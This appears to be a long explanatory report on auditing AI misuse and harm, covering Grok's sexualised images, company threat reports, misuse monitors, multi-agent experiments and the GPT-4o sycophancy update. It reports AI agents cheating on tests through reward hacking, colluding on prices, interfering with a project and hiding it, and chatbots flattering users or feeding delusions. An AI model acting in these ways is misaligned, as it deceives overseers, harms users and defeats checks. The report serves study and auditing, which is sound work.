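Pramod and colleagues also checked when each monitor first raised an alarm. They counted an alarm as timely if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. When the harm was divided over requests, all the monitors did poorly on this measure, even those with a high AUC. After a late alarm, the company may still be able to ban the account, but it can't recover stolen data. The researchers allowed monitors to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts, which is far too many for a large product.

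Following an account works only if the account corresponds to one person. Brown and colleagues assume it does, as do Isak and Dressman, but Anthropic's cases show two ways this assumption can fail. In one case, several operators with separate tools belonged to the same operation, which the investigators recognised by comparing the operators' methods and aims. In another, an attacker used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks, so a history kept for that key would have mixed the attacker's requests with an honest customer's.

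Some misuse is easiest to see across the whole population of users. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a nonprofit that investigates online abuse, collected about 1,600 requests for abusive images that people made to Grok during one hour on 7 January 2026. CIR's *Grok'd* reports that more than half used similar or repeated wording, a pattern that someone reading one request at a time would miss. The analysts had searched by keyword, which favours repeated wording, so the true share may be lower. Anthropic can look for such patterns in private conversations with Clio, its tool for clustering summaries, and has credited Clio and similar methods with helping it find accounts to ban. Clio is better at detecting misuse by large numbers of people than by a few careful ones.

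### An outside audit: sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users edit pictures on the site with Grok in one click. Users began asking Grok to undress the people in the pictures, and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation, estimated how many sexualised images there were. CCDH's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) describes the method:

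1. **The total.** Grok posted about 4.6 million images on X between 29 December and 8 January.
2. **The sample.** Researchers drew 20,000 of these at random.
3. **The labels.** An AI tool labelled a photorealistic image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. For images of children, people reviewed what an AI-assisted search had picked out and confirmed that the person was clearly under 18.
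4. **The extrapolation.** The tool labelled 12,995 images as sexualised, or 65%, which scales up to about 3 million. The 101 sexualised images of children scale up to about 23,000.

The sample was large enough that the sampling error on the estimate of 3 million is only about 30,000 images either way, but the labelling error could be ten times that. CCDH gives the tool an *F1 score* of 95%, a measure that combines the share of sexualised images it finds with the share of its flags that are correct. The score doesn't show how many of the tool's mistakes are false flags and how many are misses. The true total could therefore be anywhere from about 2.7 million, if they were all false flags, to about 3.3 million, if they were all misses.

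Chance affects the estimate for children more, because it rests on 101 images. The 95% interval runs from about 19,000 to 28,000. The estimate may also be too low, since reviewers saw only the images the search had selected and excluded anyone whose age was unclear.

A larger problem is that the figure of 3 million does not separate non-consensual images from others. It would include a picture of an invented person, or one made by a woman who asked Grok to change the colour of her own bikini. CCDH had neither the requests nor the original photos, and it stated that it could not assess how many images people had made without consent. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor with an AI-written summary, nevertheless describes all 3 million as non-consensual. A bigger sample would not have solved this problem,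 because the images alone don't show whether the people in them were real or had consented.

Other groups measured the same product differently. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported The New York Times's own estimate, which covered only women. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (AI Forensics, 2026) counted people in minimal clothing.

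| Source | What it examined | Period | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 20,000 images | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone, including in swimwear | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 images | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
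| Fontana and colleagues | 50,041 conversations | 19 February to 27 March | Explicit requests for intimate images of a real person that Grok fulfilled | 3.05% |

The first three figures are broadly consistent, given their different definitions, and they support CCDH's conclusion that sexualised images were a very large part of Grok's output on X. Fontana and colleagues' figure is much lower because they used a stricter definition and collected their data after X had restricted the feature, though the two effects are hard to separate. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026) found that the share of images with people in minimal clothing had already fallen from around half to below 10% by 13–14 January.

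Fontana and colleagues came closer to measuring abuse, because they could read the requests. A language model flagged 2,643 conversations, and a person checked them all and confirmed 1,526. In 57 of these, users presented themselves as the person in the picture. They put the prevalence between 2.94%, which excludes those 57 conversations, and 3.05%, which includes them.

That range is too narrow because it reflects only the doubt about those 57 cases. The images in another 1,436 conversations were no longer available, perhaps because X had removed them as abusive. If all of them were abusive, the rate would be 5.8%. The model may also have missed cases. The researchers checked 100 conversations it had flagged and 100 it had not, and its reported sensitivity of about 98% corresponds to roughly one miss among the unflagged ones. But those 100 represent about 47,000 unflagged conversations,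 so one miss per 100 would mean about 470 more cases and a rate of about 4%.

Of the 839 users behind the confirmed cases, 170 had more than one case and accounted for 56% of the total. Account-level detection could therefore prevent a lot of the abuse. The other 669 users appeared once each, so a detector that flagged users only after a second offence would have missed them, unless they had made other requests outside the sample.

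### The company's response and what a model test would have missed

X and its owner xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not respond to The New York Times. When the news agency AFP asked about CCDH's estimate, xAI sent an automated reply, "Legacy Media Lies" (*Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says*, AFP, 2026). The reply contained no other figure, although X is much better placed to produce one because it has the requests and the original photos. By then, X had limited the feature on its site to paying users and announced that it would block edits showing real people in revealing clothing.

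On 14 January, before CCDH published its estimate, Musk denied knowing of "any naked underage images" from Grok. *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos of her* (Robins-Early, 2026) reports the denial alongside the survivor's lawsuit. The denial doesn't contradict CCDH's count, which included children in swimwear. In September 2026, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok was still generating banned content, according to *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026).

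Testing the image model alone could have shown that it would undress people on request, which would have been reason enough to delay the launch, but not how many people would ask. Conger and colleagues found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. The test would also have missed what happened to the images once they were posted. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH found 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample still on X on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's URL could still open the image.

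The safeguards also differed between xAI products. AI Forensics noted that while the share of such images was falling on X, people were using Grok Imagine, a separate xAI product, to make far more explicit pictures and videos. An auditor who tested only Grok's account on X in mid-January would have seen the problem shrinking. CCDH's sample had the same limitation because it covered only what Grok posted publicly.

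Outsiders can do such an audit only where the product's output is public, and even then the company can make it difficult. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over an earlier study that used data from X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending when the Grok estimate appeared. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch into sexual images on the site, which come from many tools besides Grok.

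### What the companies' own reports count

Most public evidence of misuse of private chatbots and coding agents comes from the companies that run them. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, includes case studies of romance scams and covert influence campaigns.

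These reports count operations. They are good evidence that a kind of misuse exists and of how it works, but they don't show how common it is. Anthropic writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, the enforcement team, outside intelligence partners and public sources as sources of its cases, and each is likely to reveal some kinds of misuse more easily than others.

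Even a full list of detected cases would not give the rate of misuse. A company that finds 100 operations may have caught half of 200 or 1% of 10,000. If it finds 150 the next year, misuse may have grown, or the detectors may have improved. To calculate a rate, an auditor would need to know how many accounts the company examined and what share of real misuse it catches, and the reports give neither. A company could estimate that share by having trusted testers stage misuse from ordinary accounts without telling the enforcement team. It could also have investigators review a random sample of accounts in full.

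The same caution applies to Anthropic's finding that none of the misuse involved its strongest models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, apart from one case of copying a model's abilities. Safeguards may have kept misusers away, as Anthropic suggests. But fewer misusers may have had access to those models, or the misuse may have been harder to detect.

Even large counts of banned accounts are an unreliable measure of misuse. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025, but the company bans accounts for breaking any of several policies, including one on which countries it serves, and one person may open many accounts. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) describes an Anthropic study of 832 accounts banned for malicious hacking, of which 67.3% used AI for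 offensive tools such as malware. The study covers only hackers Anthropic caught, so if Anthropic detects malware more easily than deceptive emails, the share among all hackers who use Claude could be much lower.

### From attempts to harm

A request for help with a crime may not lead to harm. The system may refuse, its answer may be useless, or the user may never act on it. Grok's output could itself be harmful, because an abusive image was public as soon as Grok posted it. For most other misuse, an auditor has to find out what happened after the system answered.

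Transcripts sometimes show whether misuse succeeded, particularly when agents do the work. Anthropic reports that a Russian espionage group used AI throughout its operations and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Other evidence is weaker. Criminals who broke into an energy company said they could remotely control the electric-car chargers in its customers' homes, and Anthropic presents this as their claim. An auditor should record attempts, confirmed results and unverified claims separately, and ask the victims about the results where possible. Even a confirmed theft shows only that AI was involved, not how much harm it added. The auditor could estimate that by comparing the espionage group's campaigns before and after it began using AI, though the group may have changed in other ways too.

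Hotlines and police can provide evidence that doesn't depend on an AI company. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline for child sexual abuse material, counted 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 that its analysts assessed as realistic abuse (IWF, 2026). The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. Better reporting alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase, but the count includes only material that reached the hotline. In the United States, police have arrested people for making abuse material with Grok, in some cases after reports from X, according to *Grok stories* (Masnick and Bode). Arrests provide stronger evidence about individual cases but cover fewer cases than the hotline's count.

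An AI company's own records show only what happened on its systems. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that misusers increasingly use several models, and the 2026 report of the same title describes a Chinese influence operator who did so. Each company may then hold transcripts that look harmless, and nobody can read them together because no auditor works across companies. In the Russian espionage case, Anthropic could see how the group used Claude, while Microsoft had already published a report on the group's attacks through hotel wifi.

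This also means that adding up the companies' figures would not give an accurate total. An operation that used both ChatGPT and Claude could be counted twice, and one that ran entirely on a downloaded open-weight model would not appear in either company's report.

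## Testing for harmful behaviour that arises among AI agents

A group of AI agents can do harm that nobody planned, unlike a misuse campaign spread over several chatbots, where a person has planned how the harmless-looking pieces fit together. *Emergent behaviour* is what a group or a whole system does that testers could not have predicted by testing each part separately. Companies now run agents in teams that build on one another's work, so auditors need a way to detect emergent behaviour without mistaking bad luck for it.

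### Telling emergence from chance

An auditor who sees a team of agents misbehave should make two comparisons before calling the behaviour emergent. The first is with the same agents working alone, on the same tasks and with the same instructions. The second is with the misbehaviour expected by chance from the same number of independent agents, because a bigger group has more opportunities to go wrong.

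Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how often AI coding agents cheated on programming problems. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. If 16 such agents worked side by side without affecting one another, the chance of at least one cheater would be

1 − 0.93^16 ≈ 0.69, or 69%.

The auditor should therefore expect one cheater in a team of 16. Eight would suggest that the agents are not acting independently, since independent agents would produce that many in only about four teams in a million.

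This calculation assumes that every problem is equally tempting. If all 16 agents receive the same unusually tempting problem, eight of them might cheat without influencing one another. A safer baseline is to run 16 agents separately on that problem and count how many cheat.

An auditor can also mistake the effect of an instruction for an effect of being in a team. When Vaid put agents in teams with a shared record of one another's work, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. The team instructions included a sentence that the lone agents had not received, saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave lone agents this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and when Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did. The sentence had caused the first-round cheating, which was therefore not emergent by the test above.

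*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer case of emergence. In each round of a game, two randomly picked agents each choose one of two words, and both score if the words match. Each agent remembers only its latest rounds. GPT-4o agents started out neutral between "White" and "African", but groups settled on "African" more often as they grew, from 63% of runs in the smallest groups shown to 100% in the largest. A tester who looked only at single agents would have expected groups to settle on each word equally often. Llama agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

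### What can go wrong in a group

The right comparison depends on the kind of failure. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts group failures by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* happens when agents share a goal but act in incompatible ways. Hammond and colleagues trained one model to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, following US rules, and another to pull over to the left, following Indian ones. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each model had learned a workable rule, so testing either one with copies of itself might not have revealed the problem.

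*Conflict* happens when agents with different goals get a worse result than they could have, for example by exhausting a shared resource. *Collusion* happens when agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven conditions that make such failures more likely: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, feedback loops, difficulty making credible commitments, goals or abilities that only the group has, and security weaknesses. Some of these can cause harm whatever the agents' goals. To illustrate network effects, the researchers had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. The model could answer about 96% of factual questions using the original articles but fewer than 60% using the eighth rewrite, whereas a test of one rewrite would have shown only a small loss.

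### Setting up a group test

Group size is the hardest choice because results don't reliably stop changing at any size. Flint and colleagues found that for some pairs of words the outcome was certain with only two agents, while for others chance still mattered in groups of about 10,000. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how strongly agents follow a majority in groups of 20 to 500, and found that larger groups were at least as susceptible as groups of 50. An auditor should therefore test several sizes, including one near the size in use.

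The auditor also has to decide which agents can see one another's work. Copying the connections from the designers' diagram may not reproduce the product's, because the diagram may be wrong. OpenAI, for example, had meant to isolate the roughly 1,200 agents that, according to the AI safety group Redwood Research, used an unsanctioned message board before many of them attacked Hugging Face. The auditor should add shared memory, such as a common file, and incentives, such as an automatic check that accepts work, one at a time. Otherwise nobody can tell which one changed the behaviour.

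To test whether harmful behaviour spreads among agents, an auditor can wait for a first bad example to appear or plant one. Waiting shows how often this happens, but the groups where an example appears may differ from the rest in other ways. Planting one avoids this problem. The auditor should choose its position in the group at random, because an agent with many connections can influence more of the group than one at the edge, and should run matching groups without it for comparison.

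### How an accepted cheat spreads

Vaid's study uses planted examples to test reward hacking, or cheating for a better score. The problems came from ImpossibleBench, a set in which one of the visible tests requires a wrong answer, so correct code always fails it. An agent could pass every test only by tailoring its code to the tests, which the instructions prohibited. The instructions also required agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. Agents in teams could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, usually with each submission labelled accepted or rejected.

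Vaid ran 17 experiments on six models and *preregistered* each one, fixing its sample size, main outcome and analysis before it began. The total of 20,111 agents counts each agent once per round. About 80% of them ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, so there is less evidence about the other five models.

In teams whose record came entirely from live agents, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Problems that tempt agents to cheat could explain part of that gap, since they lead to both more cheats in the record and more cheating afterwards. In other experiments, Vaid controlled what the agents saw. The table gives some of the main comparisons, all on GPT-5.6 Luna unless otherwise noted.

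| What Vaid changed | Cheating without the change | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| Added one accepted cheat to the record | 44% | 96% |
| The same, for GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| The same, for GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |
| Added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| Added an honest agent's warning about a cheat with no label | 64% | 21% |
| Showed an accepted cheat on an earlier problem, in the same conversation | 32% | 70% |
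| The same, but a fresh agent took over with only written notes | 32% | 39% |

Combining ten such comparisons, Vaid estimates that seeing an accepted cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by 119, with a 95% interval of 72 to 197. That increase would raise a 4% rate of cheating to about 83%. Another way of combining the results gives a factor of 63.

Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. That is good evidence about this task, but perhaps not about Anthropic's models in general. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues (2026) found the reverse ordering in another setting, where Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

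Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, also cheated. A company that measured only how often its reviewer caught cheating would have recorded a near-perfect result.

Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, which fits the finding that they copied the same code much more often when the record labelled it accepted. The record also gives them a working method, which would explain why so many copied rejected cheats. If permission is the problem, the company should accept work only after it passes hidden tests. If the method is the problem, the company should also remove rejected cheats from the record, a fix Vaid has not yet tested.

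Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted the cheat. In one experiment, after a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82% when it was labelled as accepted. A note in the record itself made little difference.

### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see six neighbours' code from the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. No submission carried a label. On one problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings, cheating was at 12% after three rounds.

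Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This difference does not reliably show the effect of having a cheating neighbour, because Vaid did not assign those neighbours at random. An agent that cheats early can lead its neighbours to cheat, and it then has cheating neighbours. The comparison between silent and warning agents is stronger evidence, because Vaid decided which networks got warnings.

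The spread of cheating also depended on the problem. On the second problem Vaid used in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, even though each network had a planted cheater. The networks provide more than 9,000 observations of agents but cover only two problems, so they show that cheating can spread through a large group but not how often it would.

### What the experiments settle

Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference in behaviour to what they changed. In experiments on people, it makes groups alike on average. With AI agents the comparison can be even closer, because researchers can give copies of the same model the same problem and change one word in the record. Vaid's experiments are therefore strong evidence that, on these problems, the accepted label caused more cheating among the models that responded to it.

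Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they don't show how often one appears in a company's own teams of agents. Every task was also a programming problem with a faulty test, whereas agents that answer customers' letters may have no automatic check to game, or may have one that works properly.

According to the technology site tbreak, researchers at Google DeepMind set 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures, with a shared library and a program that checked proofs. One agent found a hole in the checker, and fake solutions spread to the remaining open problems within 27 minutes. The researchers had not planted the first cheat. Other agents audited the fakes, messaged their peers and filed complaints without any human alerting them. The experiment used only one swarm and had no matching swarm without the library, so it can't show how much the sharing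 contributed.

### Pricing agents that don't compete

Comparing a group of agents with agents working alone is not a useful test for collusion, because an agent that is the only seller in a market should charge a high, monopoly price anyway. Researchers instead compare the group's prices with a benchmark from economic theory, the price at which no firm could earn more in a single round by changing its own price.

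In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own firm's sales and profit. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation or that the rival was a machine. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

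The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Both led to prices and profits above the competitive level. One set repeated the importance of profit and brought total profits close to those of a monopolist. The other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more and led to substantially lower prices. Both sets look innocuous, so an auditor who read them for signs of collusion would find none. In an August 2026 revision, Fish and colleagues report that the results still hold with GPT-5.2.

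To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers returned a market to an earlier round, replaced one agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and reran the market from there. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so concern about price wars was at least part of the cause. An auditor could use the same method on other groups of agents to check whether a suspicious line in a transcript affects what the agents do.

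Most of this research has used markets in which every firm runs the same model. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, mixed models from four companies in markets of four firms, with 20 runs of 200 rounds for each of 11 combinations. Lee measures collusion by how far profits have moved from the competitive level to the monopoly level:

collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

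In Lee's market, each item costs 1.00 to make. Each firm earns about 0.08 a round at the competitive price of 1.33 and about 0.20 at the monopoly price of 2.05. High prices are hard to sustain because a firm that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 raises its own profit to 0.34 and lowers theirs to 0.08.

Even so, markets of four Claude agents reached an index of 79%, Gemini markets 72% and DeepSeek markets 24%. GPT markets scored no higher than the competitive level because their prices drifted above the monopoly price and they lost customers. An auditor who looked only at profits would have missed these higher prices.

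Mixing models did not reliably bring prices down. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, while those that included Claude were less collusive. Only the market with one firm per model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Testing a pricing tool against copies of itself is therefore a poor way to predict how it will behave among rivals. Lee used each company's cheapest model with reasoning at its lowest setting, so these rankings may not apply to stronger models.

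Gemini agents tended to raise prices, but the Claude and DeepSeek agents in the same markets priced slightly below them and earned more. This makes it harder to decide whom to hold responsible, since the firm whose agent leads prices up may not be the one that profits. Lee notes that antitrust law generally requires an agreement, and these agents made none. Telling agents not to collude may not solve the problem either. Lee cites work by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which an outside enforcement mechanism reduced collusion but a prohibition in the instructions did not.

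*Institutional AI* (2026) describes research by Affonso in which a sales platform and its sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of AI shopping assistants. An audit of the sellers alone would miss the platform's part in this.

### When many products share a model

Agents can also fail together without any contact. If many companies build products on one model, a weakness in the model may appear in all those products at once. Using different models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, when random choice would give 33%. On another set, which more models had answered, they did so 42% of the time,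 when random choice would give 13%.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same architecture, had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This matters for audits that use one model to check another. In the study, a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

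In a simulated job market, each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank the applicants, the share was around 20%. Some of those applicants may have been poorly suited to the job, so errors shared by the models may not explain the whole difference. Still, checking each firm's model separately would not reveal how many people all 20 firms had rejected.

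Correlation also makes a test smaller than it looks. Suppose an auditor runs n agents in groups of m. Let ρ be the correlation between agents in the same group, which is 0 if their behaviour is unrelated and 1 if they always behave alike. For estimating an average rate, the test carries about as much information as this number of independent agents:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Testing 1,000 agents in groups of 50, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, is equivalent to running about 39 independent tests (1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.5)). If none of the 1,000 agents misbehaved, the auditor could rule out a misbehaviour rate above roughly 7%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 independent tests.

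Splitting the same 1,000 agents into groups of five would raise the effective number to 333, but groups of five may not behave like groups of 50. Running more groups of the realistic size is usually better, even if each costs more. The auditor can estimate ρ from a pilot by checking how much more the groups differ from one another than chance would explain. The 60% agreement that Kim and colleagues found is not a value for ρ, because it describes matching wrong answers from different models, not how agents in a group behave.

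### A good average and a repeated fault

Waymo's driverless cars have a much better average safety record than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports an independent study of roughly 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo itself reports an 82% reduction in crashes that cause injury, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026).

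In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's self-driving cars from the state's freeways. Three of them had entered the same active construction closure on Route 101, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The department had already restricted the cars over similar incidents in May, and Waymo had taken corrective steps, but the problem came back. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, quotes the department's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in every area that had them. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists these areas as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

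The crash figures and the order are consistent. Driving into a closed lane isn't a crash unless the car hits something, so the average can stay low while cars keep entering places where people are working. Active closures are also a small part of all driving, so a fault that appears only there barely affects a rate per million miles.

Self-driving cars that share software can all misread a road closure under the same conditions, whereas one person's mistake doesn't spread to every other driver. An auditor of a fleet should therefore report results for particular conditions, such as errors per thousand encounters with a closure, and trace incidents to their causes. If three cars drive into one closure, the cause may be a single fault shared by the whole fleet. The auditor should also test any fix at other closures, because a fix that works only at the original site would leave the fault in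 place.

### Do simulations predict deployment?

Most of the evidence about groups of AI agents comes from simulations, but data from real markets support some of it. Simple learning programs reached high prices in laboratory markets. According to research that Lee reviews, profit margins in the German petrol market rose after two local rivals both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did, which is the pattern an emergent effect should produce. The software was not based on language models, but the result makes it harder to dismiss the newer experiments as artificial. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, concludes from three incidents in the past year that safety properties often fail to carry over from single agents to groups.

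Simulated results are also open to doubt because small details can change them a great deal, as the pricing instructions and Vaid's acceptance sentence did, and a tester can't know every detail of a future deployment. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for simulated workplaces in which single agents would misbehave. In one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with a research project without permission in 19 of 20 runs, and hid it in 11. The researchers warn against ranking models by such rates, because they had adjusted the scenario while testing it on some models and not others. In 12 of the runs, Gemini also wrote that it might be in a test, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to infer.

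Running thousands of the strongest agents is expensive, so Hammond and colleagues suggest training smaller models to stand in for them. Flint and colleagues replaced the model entirely with a table of its probabilities for every possible memory, after checking that the table gave nearly the same results as live agents. That worked because their agents only chose between two words. Nobody could write such a table for agents that edit code and send messages. Anthropic says it is still very uncertain about how agents interact at scale.

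Doubts about simulations apply mostly to rates. A simulation can show that a behaviour is possible, or which of two safeguards works better under the same conditions, but there is much less reason to trust a simulated estimate that, say, 30% of agents will cheat. OpenAI checked its simulated forecasts for ChatGPT against real conversations after release. Developers could do the same for teams of agents, publishing a forecast before release and comparing it with what the agents do afterwards.

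A company with hundreds of agent teams could also run the experiment in its product. It could pick half the teams at random, remove rejected work from their shared records, and compare how often the two halves cheat. Because agents in the same team affect one another, the company would have to assign whole teams and measure its sample size in teams.

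## Measuring harm that builds up among a product's users

A chatbot and its user can also influence each other over time, with results that neither would have produced alone. Suppose someone who suspects a neighbour of spying asks a chatbot whether a parked van means anything. A sympathetic reply would probably pass a safety test. But if the person returns every day with new evidence and gets similar replies, they may be certain of a conspiracy after a month, even though no single reply persuaded them. People can also gradually come to depend on a chatbot or stop trusting their own judgement. Schwartz and colleagues call such long-term results *second-order effects*, as opposed to first-order effects such as a false or toxic answer.

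*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages, or about 20,600 per person. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Many of the participants came from a support group, so these figures don't measure how common such conversations are among chatbot users in general.

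### How users and a chatbot change each other

*Sycophancy* is the tendency to put agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy. Developers train chatbots partly on users' ratings, so if users reward agreeable answers, training makes the chatbot more agreeable. Users who get used to that may then want more of it.

There is good evidence that people favor sycophantic AI replies. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment about conflicts with other people. Participants who got sycophantic replies rated the replies 0.63 points higher and their own likelihood of returning 0.82 points higher. They also felt more strongly that they were in the right, and their willingness to repair the conflict fell by 1.3 points from a starting level of about 5.1.

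Whether training then makes the chatbot worse depends on how the developer uses the ratings. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found that users of Anthropic's Claude gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or taking over their decisions. But when the researchers tested a model of the kind that scores answers during Claude's training, selecting the answers it scored highest did not substantially change how often these risks appeared. OpenAI gave users' ratings a more direct role in training in 2025, and its chatbot changed noticeably.

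### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

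The update did well in *offline evaluations*, tests run on fixed sets of prompts before release. These covered maths, coding, chat and personality, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also ran an *A/B test*, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with other users'. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in The New York Times, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

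Expert testers had noticed something wrong, although accounts differ on how clearly they said so. OpenAI writes that some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, the company gave more weight to good user data than to these warnings.

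OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained of absurd flattery. When one asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began a full rollback on Monday. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

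The public noticed only the most obvious part of the fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged this when he complained about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

In its review, OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems, including problems with personality, block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and publish known limitations with each update. These changes make it harder to overrule a warning like the one in April. But a sycophancy test scores answers, so OpenAI would need other evidence to learn how months of those answers affect people.

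### What has happened since

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model, and it was less validating. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but unable to pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI said it had made meaningful improvements on this. But the commercial pressure remained, and in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

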